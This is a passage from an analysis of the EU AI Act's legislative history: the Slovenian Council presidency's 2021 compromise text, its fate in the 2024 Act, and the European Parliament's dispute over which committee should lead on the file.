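The only reason the presidency gave for this change, in the progress report, was that it did not want to limit the ban to the public sector.

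### Manipulation and the exploitation of weakness

The presidency extended the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability to also cover those due to people's "social or economic situation". It also changed the test of intent in this ban and in the ban on subliminal techniques. The Commission's proposal banned systems used "in order to" distort behaviour, while the Slovenian text bans those whose objective or effect is to distort it. Recital 16 confirms that harm can build up over time and need not be intentional.

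This addresses several of the criticisms made in April and July, but not the one about financial harm. A system that finds people in debt and steers them towards ruinous loans would now exploit a listed vulnerability, but it would still be banned only if it caused physical or psychological harm, or was reasonably likely to. For purely financial harm, recital 16 refers consumers to the existing directive on unfair commercial practices.

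### Live identification by police

The presidency's text widened two of the three purposes for which the Commission's proposal allowed police to use real-time remote biometric identification in public places. It would also let police use it against threats to critical infrastructure or people's health, and to look for convicts, such as escaped prisoners, as well as suspects and perpetrators.

The critical infrastructure ground could apply widely, because the new definition in Article 3 covers any asset or system necessary for a service essential to "vital societal functions or economic activities". Under the Slovenian text, police could seek permission to scan faces in public places near an unstaffed electricity substation if someone planned to sabotage it, even though the sabotage might endanger nobody's life.

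The text also mentions bodies that act on behalf of the police, which the presidency called a clarification. A private contractor working for the police would come under the ban but could also use the exceptions.

The text is stricter than the Commission's on urgent cases, because police could no longer wait until after the use to request authorisation. They had to request it without undue delay while the system was still running, and stop immediately if it was refused. The progress report says the presidency had "extended" the authorisation process, which gives the impression that the rule became more lenient.

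### The high-risk list

The presidency added three kinds of system to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses:

- systems that control digital infrastructure or serve as its safety components, because more and more of public and economic life depends on it;
- systems that control emissions and pollution, because failures can do irreversible damage to health and the environment;
- systems that insurers use to set premiums, underwrite policies and assess claims, because bad ones can exclude people financially or discriminate against them.

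The last of these met part of the complaint by BEUC, the consumer organisation, that the Commission had left out health insurance.

In the law enforcement part of the list, the presidency removed crime analytics (systems that search large data sets for unknown patterns or hidden relationships) and narrowed the entry on detecting deep fakes.

The Commission would have to assess every 24 months whether the high-risk list and the list of AI techniques needed amending. Malgieri and Tiani welcomed this as a duty to update the high-risk list every two years, but the text requires only the assessment, so the Commission could leave the list unchanged.

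### Article 52a and general-purpose AI

The most important addition was a new article on general-purpose AI systems. Recital 70a describes them as systems with generally applicable functions, such as image and speech recognition, video generation, question answering or translation.

These systems were a problem for the Commission's approach, because outside regulated products a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose is on a list. The intended purpose is the use that the provider names in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general image recogniser may have no such use or may have thousands. The presidency solved this by defining general-purpose systems, in Article 3(12), as having no intended purpose. Under Article 52a, selling or using such a system does not by itself bring it under the regulation, whether or not it is open source.

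Suppose firm A sells a general image recogniser. Firm A has no duties under the regulation. Firm B buys the software and builds it into a system that detects people on a motorway and stops the traffic. Safety components for managing road traffic are on the high-risk list, so the finished system is high-risk. Article 52a makes B its provider, with all of a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, even if B hasn't changed A's code.

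If a city bought A's software and set it up for the same job itself, the city would become the provider and have far more duties than a user.

B, or the city, would find some of the provider's duties difficult to meet because they depend on things only A knows. The presidency had not yet changed the Commission's strict rule on the quality of training data, but A collected those data, and B may never have seen them. According to recital 70a, A "should cooperate, as appropriate" with firms such as B, but Article 52a contains no duty to do so. A recital helps to interpret a law and doesn't normally create obligations on its own, so B would have to get what it needed through its contract with A. That might work between two large companies, but a small firm seems less likely to get much from a very large one.

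The article also gives A a reason to keep its advertising vague. A becomes the provider if it markets the same software for traffic safety under its own name, but probably not if it advertises "image recognition for every need" and lets customers decide how to use it.

### What still worried the member states

The progress report lists four further matters that the presidency had not tried to settle.

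Many delegations found the requirements for high-risk systems vague and wanted practical guidance, for instance on data quality and on what to tell users. They also thought some requirements were too strict. Error-free and complete data appeared "almost impossible" to achieve in most cases, and a number of delegations wanted it to be required only as far as possible.

Several member states doubted whether the provider should carry most of the duties, since many firms handle an AI system and their roles aren't always clearly separated. Article 52a had dealt with one version of this problem by moving the duties to firms further down the supply chain, but the general question remained open.

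Delegations also feared that small firms could not afford to comply and that the fines might be excessive for them. Many warned that companies could face conflicting obligations under the AI law, data protection law and product safety law.

DIGITALEUROPE had raised most of these points over the summer, sometimes in nearly the same words. People affected by AI systems hardly appear in this part of the report. Malgieri and Tiani noticed the same gap in the compromise text, which gave individuals no new rights or remedies at a time when 114 organisations were asking for them.

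### The criticism and the presidency's reasons

EDRi's *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*, an update on the negotiations, treated the national security exclusion as part of a trend towards "increasing loopholes". Malgieri and Tiani gave the example of a biometric recognition system developed for national security, which would be exempt even from the bans in Article 5. They feared that developers would therefore leave out safeguards from the start and that the system would make more mistakes in use.

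The presidency relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. This is a serious argument for limiting what the EU can tell an intelligence service to do, but a weaker one for exempting the products that private companies develop for such a service. Under recital 12, a military system comes back under the regulation once someone uses it for another purpose. The text has no equivalent sentence for national security systems, so it is unclear whether the regulation applies when an intelligence service passes its software on to the police.

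The presidency exempted research because it wanted to respect the freedom of science. Malgieri and Tiani replied that experiments with emotion recognition, or with sorting people by pseudoscientific traits, can themselves violate people's rights. They suggested giving researchers easier access to regulatory sandboxes, where authorities could suspend the rules under supervision. Recital 12a calls for all research to follow recognised ethical standards, but Article 2 does not make the exemption depend on them.

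Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, published both Council documents and drew attention to the wider grounds for police use of biometrics and to the bodies acting for the police. It noted that the changes were in line with earlier comments circulated in the Council. EDRi objected that the presidency had left the Commission's wide exemptions in place. The presidency gave no reason for adding critical infrastructure, health and convicts. In its accompanying note, it described the list of purposes only as "slightly extended".

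Malgieri and Tiani warned that without the high-risk safeguards, crime analytics systems could produce false correlations and lead to unnecessary arrests. Again, the presidency recorded the deletion from the high-risk list without explaining it. Some of the most contested changes are therefore not explained in either document, but the written comments from the 18 member states may contain the reasons.

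*General-purpose AI.* The presidency argued in its progress report that the maker of a general-purpose system may have little or no influence over whether a later product complies. Malgieri and Tiani accepted that the change could reduce the burden on developers, but saw a "slippery slope" towards gaps in protection and fewer duties at the design stage. The presidency's argument is a good one for duties that depend on the final use, such as human oversight on a motorway. But the maker has far more influence than any later buyer over the training data and the testing of the original model, so the same argument supports placing those duties on the maker.

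Malgieri and Tiani praised the bans on social scoring by companies and on exploiting economic hardship, but complained that emotion recognition was still not high-risk. They were right about its use by employers and shops, but Annex III did list its use by police and migration authorities.

### What survived in the 2024 Act

France took over the presidency in January 2022, and the Czech Republic followed in July. The Council's position of December 2022 kept several of the Slovenian changes, including the wider social scoring ban and the protection for people in a difficult social or economic situation, according to eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiations with Parliament then settled the final form of the changes.

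| Slovenian change, November 2021 | In the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| National security exempt | Kept, but a system that moves to other uses comes under the Act |
| Research exempt | Kept, except for tests in real-world conditions |
| AI must learn, reason or model | The system must "infer" how to generate outputs; the list of techniques is gone |
| Social scoring ban covers companies | Kept |
| Ban covers social or economic vulnerability | Kept |
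| Live identification for threats to critical infrastructure or health | Dropped as separate grounds |
| Live identification to find convicts | Kept in substance, for serious offences |
| Urgent police requests during use | Police must ask within 24 hours; if refused, they must stop and delete the data |
| Digital infrastructure high-risk | Kept for safety components of critical digital infrastructure |
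| Emissions control high-risk | Dropped |
| Insurance high-risk | Kept for life and health insurance only |
| Crime analytics off the high-risk list | Still off |
| Review of the high-risk list every 24 months | Every year |

The EU reversed course on general-purpose AI, and the Council began that reversal before the final negotiations. The Council's position of December 2022 called for the Commission to adapt the obligations for makers of general-purpose systems through implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under an existing law. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* traces this provision to earlier Czech drafts. A year later, Parliament and Council agreed not to exclude general-purpose AI from the law, as MoFo's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* reported.

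The 2024 Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers whose models pose systemic risks must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk have lighter duties. These rules have applied since August 2025.

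Part of Article 52a survives in Article 25 of the Act, under which anyone who turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose becomes the provider of the high-risk system. Firm B would therefore still be responsible for its motorway system once the high-risk rules apply. Firm A's position is less certain, because the new chapter covers only models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A large model that handles text, images and code would qualify, but a simple image recogniser, the first example in the Slovenian recital, might not. Its maker would then have no duties under that chapter.

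## The European Parliament's dispute over which committee should lead

When Slovenia's redraft came out on 29 November 2021, the European Parliament had not formally begun work on the proposal, and its committees were still arguing over which should lead. The leaders of the political groups settled the dispute on 1 December, and the two committees they chose held their first joint debate on 25 January 2022.

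### What a lead committee controls

Parliament does most of its work on laws in committees. The lead committee names a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's amendments, looks for a majority among the political groups and later negotiates with the Council. The other groups appoint shadow rapporteurs, who bargain with the rapporteur over the text. All members vote at the end, but mostly on the committee's text, and anyone who wants to change it has to find a majority.

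The groups use points from a budget to get these jobs, so the number of points spent roughly shows what each job is worth. In October 2021, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) spent two points in the internal market and consumer committee (IMCO) for the report on a common phone charger. A group usually spent half a point for an ordinary opinion on another committee's law.

Under Parliament's rules of the time, several committees could work on the same law in different ways:

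- **Opinion (Rule 56).** A committee suggests amendments, and the lead committee may reject them all.
- **Association (Rule 57).** The committees divide up the text. Where an associated committee has exclusive competence, the lead committee must accept its amendments without a vote. Where competence is shared, the lead committee may reject them, but the associated committee can put them to the full Parliament.
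- **Joint committee procedure (Rule 58).** Two or more committees lead together. Their rapporteurs write a single draft, and their members debate and vote on it together.

Under a 2010 amendment in Parltrack's *1 Amendments of David MARTIN related to 2010/2061(REG)*, the group leaders could order the joint procedure only for a matter of major importance that fell "indissociably" within the remit of several committees. According to Parltrack's *Parliament's Rules of Procedure*, those committees could then use the powers of a lead committee only by acting together.

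### Who wanted the file, and on what grounds

Parliament referred the proposal to its Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee (IMCO) on 8 June 2021. *Future EU Regulation on AI* (2021), by the valve makers' association CEIR, reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, became rapporteur the next day. Five other political groups named shadow rapporteurs, but in November the Parliament's briefing *Artificial intelligence act* still described IMCO's lead as "provisional".

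Four other committees had objected by 11 October, according to IMCO's minutes of that day (European Parliament, *Protokols*, 2021). The civil liberties committee (LIBE) wanted a joint procedure. The legal affairs committee (JURI) and the industry committee (ITRE) each challenged IMCO for the lead, and the culture and education committee (CULT) asked to be an associated committee. IMCO's chair, Anna Cavazzini, asked to keep the lead and offered to let the others give opinions or be associated committees.

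The minutes give the demands without the reasons, but the proposal and Parliament's earlier work show what the main rivals could point to.

The structure of the proposal supported IMCO's case for leading. Its main legal basis was Article 114 of the EU treaty, which covers the internal market, and it followed the model of EU product safety law. IMCO was also handling the new machinery regulation, which the Commission had presented together with the AI proposal.

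LIBE could cite Article 16 on data protection, the proposal's second legal basis, which the Commission had added because of police use of biometrics. Three of the eight areas on the high-risk list were policing, migration and biometric identification, and the most disputed ban also concerned the police.

JURI had done much of Parliament's earlier work on AI. In October 2020 Parliament adopted an ethics report by Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Social Democrat, and a liability report by Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat. García del Blanco had proposed advance checks on the riskiest applications and an exhaustive list of high-risk sectors and uses, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high risk artificial intelligence systems*. The Commission's proposal looks much like this. The liability report gave JURI a weaker claim to lead on this law,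 because the proposal had no rules on compensation.

Parliament's special committee on AI, which Tudorache chaired, could not lead on the proposal because it could write only non-legislative reports. The political groups had also disagreed over that committee's remit. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees* reported that in early 2020 S&D wanted it to deal only with AI, while Tudorache's group, the liberal Renew Europe, wanted it to cover digital affairs more broadly.

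### The October resolution on policing

On 6 October 2021, during the dispute, Parliament voted 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on the use of AI by police and courts. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, had drafted it for LIBE. The resolution called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places, and on police use of private facial recognition databases. It also opposed using AI to predict individuals' behaviour from past data.

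The resolution wasn't binding, but it went well beyond the Commission's proposal, which allowed live identification for three purposes and treated crime prediction as high-risk. A rapporteur from LIBE could use such demands as a starting point for the AI Act itself.

A year earlier, the same Parliament had rejected a moratorium on facial recognition in public places. The Left group had proposed it as an amendment to García del Blanco's ethics report, so its supporters needed a majority to add it. In 2021 LIBE's report already contained the restrictions, and they would stay unless a majority voted to remove them, which is roughly the advantage a lead committee has. The comparison is imperfect because some members may have changed their minds between the two votes, after the Commission published its proposal and the data protection authorities called for a ban.

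### The failed settlement and the final one

When committees can't agree, the Conference of Committee Chairs recommends a solution and the group leaders decide in the Conference of Presidents. The chairs met online on 29 September without finding a solution. Under the recommendation of 8 October, IMCO would share the lead with JURI, and LIBE would get only shared competences, which was less than ITRE would get.

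On 14 October, the German news service Table.Media wrote in *AI regulation* (2021) that the supposed solution seemed to have rekindled the conflict.

IMCO then expected a decision on 18 November, according to its minutes in the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2021), but the group leaders did not replace JURI with LIBE as joint lead until 1 December. The Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 25 januari 2022* (2022) gives the exact terms, and its *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 21 mars 2022* (2022) lists the rapporteurs.

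| Committee | Its demand | Recommendation, 8 October | Decision, 1 December | Rapporteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMCO | Sole lead | Joint lead with JURI | Joint lead with LIBE | Brando Benifei (S&D) |
| LIBE | Joint lead | Associated, shared competences | Joint lead with IMCO | Dragoş Tudorache (Renew) |
| JURI | Lead | Joint lead with IMCO | Associated ("Rule 57+"), exclusive and shared competences | Axel Voss (EPP) |
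| ITRE | Lead | Associated, exclusive and shared competences | Same | Eva Maydell (EPP) |
| CULT | Association | Associated, shared competences | Same | Marcel Kolaja (Greens/EFA) |

The environment committee (ENVI), with Susana Solís Pérez (Renew) as rapporteur, and the transport committee (TRAN), with Josianne Cutajar (S&D), took no part in the dispute and gave ordinary opinions. The plus sign in JURI's "Rule 57+" seems to mean closer involvement than the rule required. In a similar arrangement of the time, "Rule 56+", the chairs' recommendation included invitations to the lead committee's meetings with shadow rapporteurs.

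JURI's exclusive powers covered areas such as transparency and human oversight, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022). The industry association eco also listed codes of conduct, and reported that Voss was somewhat unhappy because he had wanted JURI to lead. Eco said JURI was "left with only individual articles". This understates the importance of those articles, because human oversight is one of the main requirements for high-risk systems, and if JURI rewrote the article, IMCO and LIBE would have to accept its wording without a vote.

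### What the delay cost

Table.Media reported that the dispute lasted seven months, which is about the time from the proposal to the decision. The dispute can account for slightly less than six of those months, because Parliament did not refer the file to any committee until June. After the decision, it took almost eight weeks, including Christmas, to arrange the first joint meeting. At that meeting, members questioned Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, for two and a half hours, according to Table.Media's *European Parliament starts negotiations on AI regulation* (2022).

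The machinery regulation gives some idea of what IMCO might have done in that time. The employment committee also quarrelled with IMCO over that file, but it wanted a share of the file rather than the lead, so IMCO could carry on. On 1 December, when the group leaders had still not settled the AI dispute, IMCO was already debating amendments to its draft report on machinery, according to another European Parliament *Protokol* (2021). IMCO would probably not have got that far with the AI file, which is a harder subject, but it would at least have started work on it.

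Parliament had no draft of its own to compare with the Slovenian text until spring 2022. IAPP's *MEPs finalized draft artificial intelligence proposal* summarizes a Euractiv report that the two rapporteurs finished one on 11 April. They had planned the final vote for 9 November, about four weeks before the Council adopted its position. On that timetable, the dispute would hardly have delayed the law.

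Parliament missed the date by a wide margin. By the end of June, members had tabled some 3,000 amendments, Agence Europe reported. The two committees' draft voting list, dated May 2023, runs to 351 pages (European Parliament, 2023). Parliament adopted its position that June, half a year after the Council, and only then could the final negotiations begin. Parliament might have closed that gap if it had started work in the summer of 2021, although the number of amendments suggests that the law would have taken any committee a long time.

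### Was shared leadership worth it?

The case for sharing the lead between IMCO and LIBE was good. The proposal regulated both toys and police cameras, and IMCO had little experience with police cameras. Making LIBE an associated committee with exclusive powers over the police articles would have been simpler, but it would have been hard to separate those articles from the rest. The definition of biometric identification, the high-risk list and the enforcement rules all mattered for both policing and ordinary products, and LIBE would have had little influence over provisions outside its exclusive powers.

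The committees did not divide simply, though, into LIBE for rights and IMCO for business. In a comment on 7 May 2021 for FEPS (2021), a think tank close to the Social Democrats, IMCO's Benifei said the limits on live identification were much better than in the leaked draft but still open to abuse. He also thought it potentially "very dangerous" to let companies assess their own systems for monitoring workers, because overburdened authorities would find violations only after the damage was done. Tudorache, the LIBE rapporteur, had worried about the burden on developers. In Parliament's notice of the January meeting, also titled *Artificial intelligence act*, he spoke of boosting Europe's competitiveness as well as protecting rights.

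The two rapporteurs, who came from different political groups, also had to agree before anything went into the draft. Biometric recognition was the most obvious reason for LIBE's role, but their first joint draft, in April 2022, left it out because they had not yet resolved it, according to the summary of Euractiv's report. Parliament's 2023 position, adopted with 499 votes in favour, banned live identification in public places, without the Commission's exceptions for police. LIBE's lead may have helped, but Benifei's early comments suggest that an IMCO draft could have moved in the same direction.

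The months of argument did little to improve the result, even if sharing the lead was right. LIBE had asked for a joint procedure at the start and eventually got one with IMCO, a decision the group leaders could have made in July.

### New rules and a new dispute

By October 2022 Parliament was planning to change its procedures. Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) gave the AI Act as its first example of the disputes the changes were meant to prevent. In January 2023 the leaders of the political groups set up a working group that Roberta Metsola, Parliament's President, had proposed. Parliament adopted the resulting reform on 10 April 2024, and the new rules took effect on 16 July, at the start of the next term, according to Mańko's (2024) briefing for the European Parliamentary Research Service.

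The reform was meant to speed up the allocation of files, and it allowed Parliament to set up temporary legislative committees for proposals that fell within the remits of more than three committees. The AI proposal of 2021 would have been an obvious candidate, since five committees claimed a role. A temporary committee could have avoided the dispute over which of them should lead, but the political groups would still have had to agree on its members and its rapporteur.

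In late 2025 the committees disagreed again, this time over who should lead on the Commission's amendments to the AI Act. The Commission published the amendments on 19 November, and *Committees' dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 17 December that Parliament had confirmed IMCO and LIBE as joint leads. The dispute therefore lasted about four weeks. The new rules may have helped, but Parliament also had an earlier settlement to follow.
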